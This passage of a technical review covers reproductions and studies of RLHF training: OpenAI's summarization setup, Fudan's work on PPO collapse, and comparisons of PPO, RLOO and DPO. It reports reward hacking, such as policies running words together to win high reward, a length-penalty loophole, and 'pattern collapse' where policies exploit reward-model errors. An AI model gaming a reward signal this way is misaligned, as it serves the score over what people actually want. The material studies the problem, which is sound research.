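CarperAI's tutorial code uses the same token for padding and end of sequence (EOS). It averages the reward model's loss over every token from the point where the two summaries first differ up to, but not including, the longer summary's EOS. One reader asked in the comments why the score then came from the last token alone. CarperAI had in effect trained a different kind of reward model from OpenAI's, but the tutorial does not test whether it was worse.

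During PPO, the policy always generates 53 tokens, which correspond to OpenAI's limit of 48 because Pythia's tokenizer splits text differently. The program cuts each summary at the first EOS token. A summary without an EOS token has no valid score, so the program gives it a fixed score of −1.

The group intended this rule to encourage short, finished summaries. It has the same loophole as the full-stop rule of 2019, because a summary that would score below −1 if finished scores higher when left unfinished. For example, the largest reward model gave −3.2 to one finished summary by the 6.9-billion-parameter SFT model.

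The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so it already contains some information about what people like in a summary, but its first predictions for unfinished text are poor. For the summary above, it would initially predict −4.87 at the first token, although the finished summary scores 0.65. CarperAI's tutorial started the value model from the SFT model instead.

### What the group had to guess

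| Step | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Value model copied from the reward model | OpenAI's 2020 paper |
| Long posts cut at a line break, not mid-sentence | OpenAI's 2020 paper and code |
| Score read at the EOS token | OpenAI's 2020 code |
| Fixed number of tokens, cut at the first EOS | Inferred from OpenAI's 2020 inference code |
| Score of −1 for an answer without EOS | Guess, based on the 2019 code |
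| Reward whitening | 2019 code, tried with and without |
| PPO reuses the posts from supervised training | Guess, contradicted by OpenAI's appendix |

The guess about the −1 penalty is plausible. Huang and colleagues noticed that summaries from OpenAI's released model always end with an EOS token within the length limit, and the 2019 code had a similar rule for answers without a full stop. OpenAI's 2020 paper does not mention such a penalty.

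OpenAI trained its policies for a million episodes, each consisting of one summary, but the public training set has only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues made what they called an educated guess that OpenAI had gone through these posts about 8.6 times, but this seems to be wrong.

According to the 2020 paper's appendix, however, PPO used a larger set of 287,790 posts, because it doesn't need human-written summaries. With 5% of the posts held out, a million episodes is about 3.7 passes through the set. The notes to OpenAI's repository link only to the smaller set, so the group might have had to reuse those posts anyway. Their policies trained on each post more than twice as often as OpenAI's did, and nobody has measured the effect.

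### What OpenAI's preference data contain

The summaries in OpenAI's preference data come from human writers, supervised models and PPO policies at various stages of the project. Huang and colleagues counted the different pairs of sources that labelers had compared, and found 47 in the training data and 241 in the validation data, which researchers use to measure a reward model's accuracy.

By their counts, just four of those pairs make up 54% of the training data: human-written summaries against each of two early supervised models, and each of those models against itself. The validation data include summaries by an untrained 12-billion-parameter model, post titles used as summaries, and text by the policy that OpenAI had deliberately over-optimized to a divergence of about 260. A reward model trained on the training data is therefore tested on many kinds of text that were absent from it.

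OpenAI had disclosed much of this. According to the repository's notes, batches 3 to 10 hold the training data and later ones are mainly for evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues listed the training pairs in their appendix and admitted that they had no systematic plan for choosing them. The count for the validation data and the accompanying breakdown of reward-model accuracy are new.

The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers 62.8% of the time overall, but its accuracy varied widely by batch, from 50.8% on batch 11, which is about chance, to 77.1% on batch 13. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied less, from 63.4% to 77.1%. OpenAI documented little about how the batches differ.

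Some comparisons are harder than others, which probably accounts for part of the spread. OpenAI found that labelers and researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the most difficult pairs and 85% on the easiest. But difficulty cannot explain all of the spread, because the largest model scored 0.653 on the batch where the smallest did no better than chance. Comparing two reward models on these data requires using the same mix of batches for both.

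According to OpenAI's paper, labelers rated their confidence on a nine-point scale that ran from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other, so a 1 is as confident as a 9 and the uncertain ratings are in the middle. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fits this scale. It was right 76.5% of the time where labelers had entered 9, 79.5% where they had entered 1, and about 58% in the middle. Huang and colleagues took 1 to mean very low confidence and could not explain the high accuracy there.

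Huang and colleagues also trained on 92,858 comparisons, 43% more than the 64,832 that OpenAI reports, and do not comment on the difference. It probably matters little, because Stiennon and colleagues estimated that doubling the data raises accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so the extra comparisons would add about half a point.

### Results at three sizes

The reward models reproduce OpenAI's scaling fairly well. Average accuracy on the Reddit validation data rose from 62.8% at 1 billion parameters to 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. That is about 2.2 points per doubling in size, compared with about 1.8 for OpenAI's models. On news articles, which neither group used for training, the smallest and largest Pythia models reached 62.7% and 68.6%. OpenAI's 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter models reached 62.4% and 66.5%.

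The group used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, to judge the policies. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies also did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same test. OpenAI's own 6.7-billion-parameter policy had won about 70% of its comparisons, but people judged those, so the higher figure is not evidence that the reproduction surpassed the original.

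In one example, a man who has been with his girlfriend for five years has developed feelings for a friend. The 1-billion-parameter SFT model's summary mentions only the friend. The PPO policy's summary mentions the girlfriend and the five years, and says that he is lost. The largest reward model scored the PPO summary 2.87 and the man's own summary −1.66, which corresponds to a predicted 99% chance that a person would prefer the PPO summary.

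Two of the four policies with 1 billion parameters failed. They got a higher reward than the other two, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. They had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Their KL divergences were around 50 and 85, compared with 14 and 18 for OpenAI's final policies. With β at 0.05, a divergence of 85 reduces the reward by 4.25 points, so the reward model must have scored this text very highly.

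OpenAI had shown over-optimization by deliberately lowering β. In the reproduction, it happened at OpenAI's own setting, in half of the runs at one size. Stiennon and colleagues' main results were unlikely to reveal this because they cover only one final policy at each size. But the failures might not carry over to OpenAI's models, because the Pythia runs used a different starting model and learning rate.

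### Win rates by length

PPO policies write longer summaries than SFT models, which makes an overall win rate hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues grouped the summaries by length relative to the human-written summary of the same post. The 6.9-billion-parameter PPO policy beat the SFT model in every group, so length does not explain the whole gain.

The policy's win rate also rose with summary length. Either GPT-3.5 favours longer summaries or longer summaries are better, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Reward whitening led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate, but the difference in win rate disappeared among summaries of similar length.

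This agrees with OpenAI's original analysis. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about a third of the gap between the RLHF and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters, and that their policy would still have won about 65% of its comparisons at equal length. The training data also slightly favors longer summaries, with a median length of 32 tokens for the summaries labelers chose and 30 for those they rejected.

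### The accuracy of DPO's implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It still has a reward in a mathematical sense, which one can calculate from the policy's own probabilities:

$$\text{implicit reward} = \beta\,\big[\log P_{\text{DPO}}(\text{summary}) - \log P_{\text{SFT}}(\text{summary})\big]$$

Here each P is the probability that the model in question gives to the summary after reading the post.

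A summary gets a high implicit reward if DPO has made it more probable than it was under the SFT model. This implicit reward can be tested as a reward model by checking how often it is higher for the summary that a labeler preferred.

Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same comparisons, in the same order, as their reward models. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the reward models on the validation data at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They suspected three causes: DPO's loss applies to every token while the reward model's applies only to the EOS token, DPO's loss contains β, and DPO's objective may be harder to optimize.

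The job may be harder because β scales down the reward. With β at 0.05, as in these runs, two rewards differ by 1 only if the quantities in brackets differ by 20. Over a 32-token summary, that requires an average shift of about 0.6 in the log probability of each token. An ordinary reward model can produce the same difference through its final layer, which outputs a single number.

The result is consistent, but it comes from one dataset and one value of β, which the group chose to match PPO and did not tune for DPO. The group also did not test the suspected causes separately. Accuracy at ranking existing summaries does not measure the quality of the answers a DPO model writes. Other experiments compare DPO and PPO directly on that quality.

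### GPT-3.5 in place of people

OpenAI's labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the post. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the post and two summaries in random order and told it to judge accuracy, coverage and coherence. They do not report testing how often its choices match people's on these summaries.

GPT-3.5, used as a judge, agreed with the group's 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models 73% and 77% of the time, but with the 1-billion-parameter model only about 40% of the time. The group concluded that the smallest model had learned different preferences. But that model was only four points less accurate on human labels than the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so a drop of more than 30 points in agreement with GPT-3.5 is surprising. The low figure may reflect a quirk in GPT-3.5's judgments or a fault in the measurement.

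Later work with the same dataset shows that the choice of judge can change which algorithm ranks higher. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) includes a test of PPO and ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. With GPT-4 as judge, PPO beat the SFT model 70.4% of the time and ReMax beat it 71.2% of the time. With an open reward model as judge, the figures were 65.8% for PPO and 62.7% for ReMax. Both algorithms clearly improved on supervised training under either judge.

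The 2024 work closely reproduces OpenAI's method, using the same comparisons, β and number of episodes, and most of the same PPO settings. It reproduces the result less closely, because OpenAI's result was about what people prefer. The ranking of the three sizes is more trustworthy than the 80% figure, because the same judge compared every policy's summaries with the same human-written ones. The reward models' accuracy is the most reliable finding, because it was still measured against the choices of OpenAI's own labelers.

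## Fudan University's study of why PPO training collapses

Two of the small policies in the summarization reproduction earned high rewards for text that no reader would want. A year earlier, a group led by Fudan University in Shanghai had studied this kind of failure in chat assistants. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) varied the components of PPO one by one to find out which keep training stable. Most of the researchers belonged to Fudan's language-processing group, and three worked at ByteDance. They also presented a workshop version, *Delve into PPO* (2023), at NeurIPS.

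The group trained an English and a Chinese assistant. The English one started from LLaMA-7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, and the Chinese one from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of LLaMA-7B trained further on Chinese text. The group trained the English reward model on 160,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had released, and the Chinese one on 39,000 pairs labeled by hired professional annotators. PPO then used 20,000 queries about ordinary tasks and 8,000 that invited a harmful answer. Each machine had eight A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

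The component tests mostly used a random part of the Chinese data, and the group stopped runs once it had seen enough to compare them. The conclusions about PPO therefore rest largely on one 7-billion-parameter model in one language.

### What a collapsing run looks like

When Zheng and colleagues trained a model with an ordinary version of PPO, the average reward rose and the training losses stabilized smoothly, as they would in a successful run. But when people and GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the SFT model's, higher rewards did not mean better answers. The researchers called this "pattern collapse" because the policy had settled into a fixed way of answering that the reward model overrated.

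The problem cannot show up in the reward because the model making the mistake also produces the reward. Fudan's reward models made mistakes even on ordinary answers. When a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, the English reward model scored an answer that called it a porridge higher than one that asked for more information.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably predict how well a reward model would work in PPO either. After 200 training steps, a reward model was about as accurate as after a full pass through the data, but PPO worked poorly with the 200-step version.

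The group found three other quantities more informative. The first is the KL divergence from the SFT model, which rises as the policy moves towards text that the reward model was not trained to score. Bai and colleagues had found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of this divergence, but the Fudan group saw only a weak relationship in its smaller models. The second is the average answer length, which grew in collapsed runs.

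The third is perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about the tokens it writes:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. If the policy gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If every probability is 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. Collapsed policies had low perplexity because they kept producing the same patterns and gave each next token a probability close to 1.

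Zheng and colleagues chose these indicators by comparing good runs with bad ones, and gave no thresholds for stopping a run. Length and perplexity changed early in training under every method they tried, including the stable ones, so a change in either is only a warning. They suspected that the early change reflected a bias in the reward model.

### Testing the components

The group first tried limiting the rewards. Dividing them by a running standard deviation made no visible difference, although Engstrom and colleagues had found a similar step necessary for their simulated robots. Normalizing and then clipping the rewards did help:

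$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma_r},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

Suppose rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and δ is 0.3. Answers that score 1.6 and 9 then both count for 0.3, so the policy gets no extra reward for text that scores above 1.6. Even so, with δ at 0.3, the divergence and the other indicators kept rising, and the group expected a longer run to collapse. Looser clipping gave higher rewards later in training but not better answers.

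Treating the advantages the same way had a similar effect but was harder to tune, and it conflicted with clipping the value model's loss. Zheng and colleagues recommended adjusting only the rewards.

Adding a KL penalty made a larger difference, especially late in training. With a coefficient of 0.05, the value OpenAI used in its summarization work, the policy's answers improved while its divergence from the SFT model stayed near zero. Weaker penalties led to higher rewards and more divergence.

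An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choice of next token, could also keep a run stable. But the bonus needs a cap, and changing the cap by 10% made training fail.

PPO's clipping of probability ratios mattered much less than the KL penalty. Different clipping ranges gave similar results, and none provided the same stability as the penalty. This makes sense because clipping limits only how much the policy changes during one batch, not its total drift from the SFT model.

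The starting point of the policy was essential. When the group skipped supervised fine-tuning, the policy lost much of its ability to write coherent language and earned lower rewards as well. (Bai and colleagues had skipped that stage too, but replaced it with context distillation.)

The value model's starting point mattered less. Starting it as a copy of the reward model or of the SFT model led to similar results. But training the value model alone first, until its predictions were accurate, made the policy's training steadier. This may be because PPO computes advantages from the value model's predictions, which were far off at first in the summarization reproduction.

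Finally, the group tested the Chinese assistant on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Its score dropped after PPO, but dropped less when the group mixed pretraining text into PPO. This matches OpenAI's finding about the "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues could not remove that tax with a stronger KL penalty, even at 100 times their usual coefficient.

### PPO-max

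Zheng and colleagues combined the settings they judged best into a recipe called PPO-max. The laboratories had already published or released much of it.

| Setting in PPO-max | Where the laboratories had used it |
|---|---|
| KL penalty on each token | OpenAI's 2019 code and the InstructGPT paper |
| Rewards normalized with a running mean and variance | A related step, whitening, in OpenAI's 2019 code |
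| Normalized rewards clipped | A similar step in OpenAI's Baselines library |
| Value model copied from the reward model | OpenAI's papers of 2020 and 2022 |
| Value model trained before the policy | Apparently nowhere |
| Value model's loss clipped | A similar step in OpenAI's Baselines library |
| Pretraining text mixed in | The InstructGPT paper, with a weight of 27.8 |

The recipe also limits the size of each gradient and reuses few old answers. The group trained with it for 10,000 steps without collapse.

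Annotators then compared the English PPO-max model with the SFT model it started from. On harmful prompts, they preferred PPO-max 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%; the rest were ties. In one example, a user asked for a scam to use on old people. The SFT model outlined a fake charity with a lottery, and the PPO-max model refused. On ordinary requests the gap was smaller, with PPO-max preferred 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%. Results were broadly similar when GPT-4 made the comparisons.

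The group also had GPT-4 compare both models with ChatGPT on harmful prompts. In English, the SFT model lost 45% of comparisons and the PPO-max model lost 24%. In Chinese, the losses fell from 37% to 29%. In the paper's introduction, the group describes its models' alignment as comparable to ChatGPT's. That is too generous, since the group acknowledges in its evaluation that the models still lagged behind.

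These results show that RLHF improved on supervised training. The human evaluation did not include an ordinary PPO model, so the results don't show whether PPO-max produces better answers than ordinary PPO. An ordinary run stopped before it collapsed might have done as well. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had aimed for stability more than final performance, and that stability does not guarantee better results.

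### Mislabeled and ambiguous comparisons

Six months later the Fudan group turned to the reward model's training data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 2 and Anthropic's roughly 170,000 comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's and averaged the ten differences:

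$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x,y_w)-r_m(x,y_l)\big]$$

A large positive value means that the reward models' scores clearly match the labeler's preference. The value was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so the reward models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on the labeler's choice.

In one such pair, the responses answer a question about how to study efficiently for a test. The labeler preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average difference is −5.86. If a single reward model gave that difference, it would predict a 0.3% chance of a person making the same choice as the labeler. In another pair, the responses to someone who wants a running routine are two nearly identical questions, and the average difference is 0.0027.

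To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the held-out pairs, which they sorted by the measure into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels 16.4% of the time in the group with the lowest values, 54.4% near zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest tenths made them useful for training.

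These data were already known to be noisy, since Anthropic had reported that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The Fudan group added a way to find the doubtful pairs. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) supports the practical value of finding them. On the same dataset, a reward model trained only on robust pairs led to better RLHF than one trained on all pairs.

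The group calls the lowest pairs "incorrect", but its evidence doesn't show that they are. The test finds labels that go against the pattern in the rest of the data, and it can't distinguish an unusual but reasonable preference from a careless click. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Reversing the labels would also help a reward model predict the majority's choices whether or not the original labels were mistakes.

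Wang and colleagues tried several corrections, including reversing doubtful labels and softening them to make the reward model less confident. The corrected reward models predicted the original held-out labels less well than the uncorrected one, but did better overall once GPT-4's labels were included. In GPT-4's evaluations, policies trained with the corrected models gave clearly better answers to harmful prompts and somewhat better answers to ordinary ones. Part of this gain may be closer agreement with GPT-4, although GPT-4's judgments of finished models matched those of the group's human annotators 91% of the time.

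### Whether constraints are the key to stability

In 2023 the group concluded that constraints on the policy are the key factor in making PPO work. Surveys such as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) have since repeated the claim, and *OpenRLHF* (2024), the paper on an open-source training library, lists many of the same stabilizers. These papers show how widely people adopted the advice, but they do not test it again.

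The original evidence is narrower than the claim. PPO's clipping also constrains the policy, but it made little difference, so the finding is mainly about the KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues judged stability partly by the KL divergence, which the penalty directly limits. A penalized run would look more stable on that measure even if its answers were no better.

OpenAI had published better evidence a year earlier. Ouyang and colleagues had people rate the answers of policies trained with different KL coefficients. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. *SuperHF* (2023) reports a similar pattern in reward: −2.86 with no penalty, −1.85 with a coefficient of 0.2, and −2.13 with 0.4. Its researchers attributed the low rewards at small coefficients to unstable training. But they kept every other setting from their best run, which may have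 favored coefficients close to the one in that run.

By contrast, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had trained with almost no KL penalty. The reward model may explain the difference. Bai and colleagues used reward models of up to 52 billion parameters and found the larger ones harder to exploit. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model also benefited from lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325, while runs with smaller reward models did not.

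The most direct test is in the Fudan group's second report, where Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and trained policies against corrected and uncorrected reward models. With the uncorrected model, the divergence rose abruptly late in training and fluctuated sharply, while with the three models that corrected for doubtful labels, it rose linearly and perplexity stayed fairly steady. The penalty is therefore not always necessary for a stable run, and it seems to matter most when the reward model is easy to exploit.

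There was still a steady rise, however, and these runs lasted only 2,000 iterations. When Wang and colleagues trained policies over several rounds in the same report, they set the penalty back to 0.05.

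## Comparing PPO with simpler algorithms

The Fudan group wanted to keep PPO stable. In 2024, three other groups asked whether PPO was worth using, given that it requires training an extra network and tuning many settings. None of OpenAI and Anthropic's four papers had compared PPO with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, and they could not have compared it with DPO, which appeared only in 2023.

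Three studies appear to contradict each other. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian company Cohere, found that PPO performed worse than a much older algorithm and usually worse than DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), from a group based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found that PPO outperformed DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, found that PPO had a small advantage and that the choice of preference data had a larger effect.

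### An easier starting point

PPO came out of work on games and simulated robots, where the policy starts by behaving randomly. Two attempts at the same task can then end very differently, so an update based on a few attempts may move the policy in a bad direction, and one large bad update can ruin it. PPO's value model reduces the noise in these updates, and its clipping limits their size.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned language model hardly needs either protection, because it already writes sensible text. They measured the next-token probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT. Once it had written the first token of an answer, the model gave about 60% of the probability to its top choice and more than 90% to its top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

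A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far PPO relies on the value model. With λ at 1, a token's advantage is all the reward that followed it minus what the value model had predicted. A lower λ gives less weight to later rewards and more to the value model's predictions, so the estimate is steadier but is affected more by the value model's mistakes. OpenAI's summarization work used 0.95. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Ahmadian and colleagues tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase.

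Removing PPO's clipping did no harm either. It had taken effect less than 5% of the time, which fits the Fudan group's finding that different clipping ranges gave similar results. Both tests measured the reward model's score during training, not the quality of the answers.

Their last argument is that an algorithm does not need to treat each token as a separate decision, the way PPO does. The reward model scores only finished answers, and nothing unpredictable happens between tokens, as it might between moves in a game. The algorithm could therefore treat the whole answer as one action.

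### REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, does this. Once the reward model has scored an answer, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction that makes the answer more probable. R is the reward after the KL penalty, and b is a baseline. Without a baseline, an answer with a reward of 0.1 would become more probable even if the policy usually earned 0.8. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training, but it doesn't account for some prompts being harder than others.

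REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, solves this by sampling several answers to the same prompt. The baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. Here is a calculation with four answers and invented rewards:

| Answer | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.6 | +1.0 |
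| B | 1.0 | (1.6 + 0.7 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.8 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | (1.6 + 1.0 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.9 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | (1.6 + 1.0 + 0.7) / 3 = 1.1 | −1.0 |

RLOO makes A and B more probable and C and D less so, and every token in an answer shares the same advantage. Because an answer's baseline does not depend on the answer itself, subtracting it reduces noise without shifting the average update. (GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, which here would shrink every advantage by a quarter.)

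RLOO needs no value model, so it keeps three networks in memory where PPO keeps four. But the policy has to generate more answers per prompt.

### What the Cohere group found

GPT-4 judged the trained models on 1,000 test prompts. It compared their summaries with the human-written ones, and their dialogue answers with those that Anthropic's labelers had preferred. These are the win rates:

| Algorithm | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
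|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO without clipping, λ = 1 | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO with four answers per prompt beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. REINFORCE did about as well as a stripped-down PPO that still trained a value model and treated each token as an action, so those two features seem to have added nothing.

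Small differences in the table mean little, because with 1,000 prompts the sampling error on a difference between two win rates is about two points, not counting variation between training runs. In one column, RLOO did better with two answers than with four, which may be noise.

The PPO result for Llama looks like a failed run. The PPO-trained model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four answers per prompt and 104.4 for DPO. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. Clipping made little difference in their tests, so much of the 20-point gap between PPO and its stripped-down version probably came from λ, which users can set to 1 in PPO itself.

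The study is therefore good evidence that REINFORCE is enough for these tasks, and weaker evidence that a well-tuned PPO would do worse. It did not compare GPT-4's choices with people's or examine over-optimization, both of which are listed in its limitations section.

### How DPO can favor answers outside its data

DPO goes further than RLOO in simplifying the laboratories' recipe, since it does not even generate answers during training. It minimizes this loss over existing preference pairs:

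$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The reference model, π_ref, is usually the SFT model. The loss uses only the probabilities of the two answers in the pair, so it does not depend on how the remaining probability is distributed among other answers.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example that has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The data contain one comparison, in which a labeler preferred A to B. If the trained policy writes A with probability a and B with probability b, the DPO loss simplifies to log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is zero whenever b is zero, however small a is. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has zero loss, although nobody has judged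 C. PPO's objective rules this policy out, because the KL penalty for writing something the reference model never writes is infinite.

They also prove that, in general, any policy that is optimal for PPO with a reward model fitted to the same data also minimizes DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minima too. DPO therefore does not avoid the reward model's errors by leaving the model out. The proof covers which policies minimize the loss, but does not show that training would end up at a bad minimum.

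A toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers makes that more plausible. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored such answers too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from moving toward them.

The group then trained Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels safety and helpfulness separately. When training started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time and PPO 99.5%. Fine-tuning first on safe answers from SafeRLHF raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and training repeats. After four rounds, 99.9% of its answers were safe, although they were less helpful than PPO's according to the dataset's scoring model. Much of DPO's trouble with safety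 therefore came from training on answers unlike the model's own.

### The settings that made PPO win

Xu and colleagues added three settings to a basic PPO, one at a time. They tested the result on Anthropic's dialogue data with Llama 2 and on two sets of programming problems with the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's model for code. The dialogue column gives scores from a reward model not used in training. The programming columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts.

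| | Dialogue score | Introductory programming | Competition programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

In dialogue, basic PPO achieved nearly all of the gain. In programming, it made the model worse, but PPO with the three settings improved the model. The programming reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. At the SFT model's success rate on competition problems, a batch of 64 would contain on average at most two or three correct programs, which may be why larger batches helped so much.

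Xu and colleagues' contribution was to measure how much each of the three settings mattered, since none of them was new. Normalizing advantages is the whitening that the Hugging Face team had found in OpenAI's 2019 code, which also used batches of 1,024. Xu and colleagues credit the third setting, a reference model that slowly follows the policy, to the InstructGPT paper.

With these settings, PPO narrowly beat DPO in dialogue. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times, DPO's 30 times and neither 28 times. With only 100 prompts, a margin like that would arise by chance about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. Human judges preferred PPO's answer 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

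On CodeContest, a set of difficult competition programming problems, PPO solved 22.4%, the SFT model solved 15.2%, and DPO solved none because it wrote meaningless fragments. A score of zero suggests a failed run as much as a weak algorithm. But with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO scored slightly below the SFT model on the other problem set.

On the programming tasks, the reward came from tests rather than a reward model, so PPO had no learned model to exploit. The result therefore provides little evidence about training on human preferences.

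### Preference data and the other ingredients

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* examines the choice of algorithm along with three other choices. The researchers started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2, and averaged scores on 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, truthfulness, safety and other skills. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| What they varied | Effect on the average score |
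|---|---|
| Preference data, 14 datasets, all with DPO | From 51.5 to 61.0 |
| PPO instead of DPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 to 62.2 |
| Reward model of 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Extra mathematics and coding prompts for PPO | 62.8 to 62.4 |

They ranked the four in that order. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated each answer separately on several qualities. Anthropic's human comparisons reached 58.1. Votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena gave the lowest score, mostly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. The choice of judge mattered much more than the source of the answers, and comparisons of weak models' answers worked about as well as those of strong models' answers.

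The ranking depends partly on which options were compared. Results will vary widely across 14 datasets if several of them are poor, whereas only two algorithms were compared. For someone who already uses good data, changing the algorithm could matter as much as changing the dataset again.

Across five datasets, PPO outscored DPO by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a statistically significant average of 0.7. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Training took nine hours with DPO and about three days with PPO, plus ten hours for PPO's reward model. PPO spent more than 95% of its training time generating answers.

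The larger reward model helped mainly on the school mathematics benchmark, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. When the training prompts also came from the benchmark's own training set, accuracy reached 62%. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, because larger ones took more compute and were unstable. But they had not reported how the reward model's size affected the finished policy on a range of benchmarks.

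Some of PPO's gains were also on tests judged by GPT-4. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that the PPO models were "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high scores.

### Why the studies disagree

All three groups trained on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, and they got three different results.

| | Ahmadian and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | *Unpacking DPO and PPO* |
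|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | Tülu 2 13B |
| PPO learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes over the prompts | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Answers per PPO batch | 2,048 | 512 | 64 |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and people | 11 benchmarks |
| Result | DPO ahead, 61.9% to 32.0% | PPO ahead, 42% to 30% | Level, PPO 57.9 and DPO 57.8 |

Tuning could explain the pattern, but batch size cannot, since PPO did worst with the largest batches. Xu and colleagues trained PPO at ten times Cohere's learning rate and for more passes. They also set λ to 1, the value the Cohere group had found best, so their success with PPO is compatible with the Cohere group's doubts about relying on the value model.

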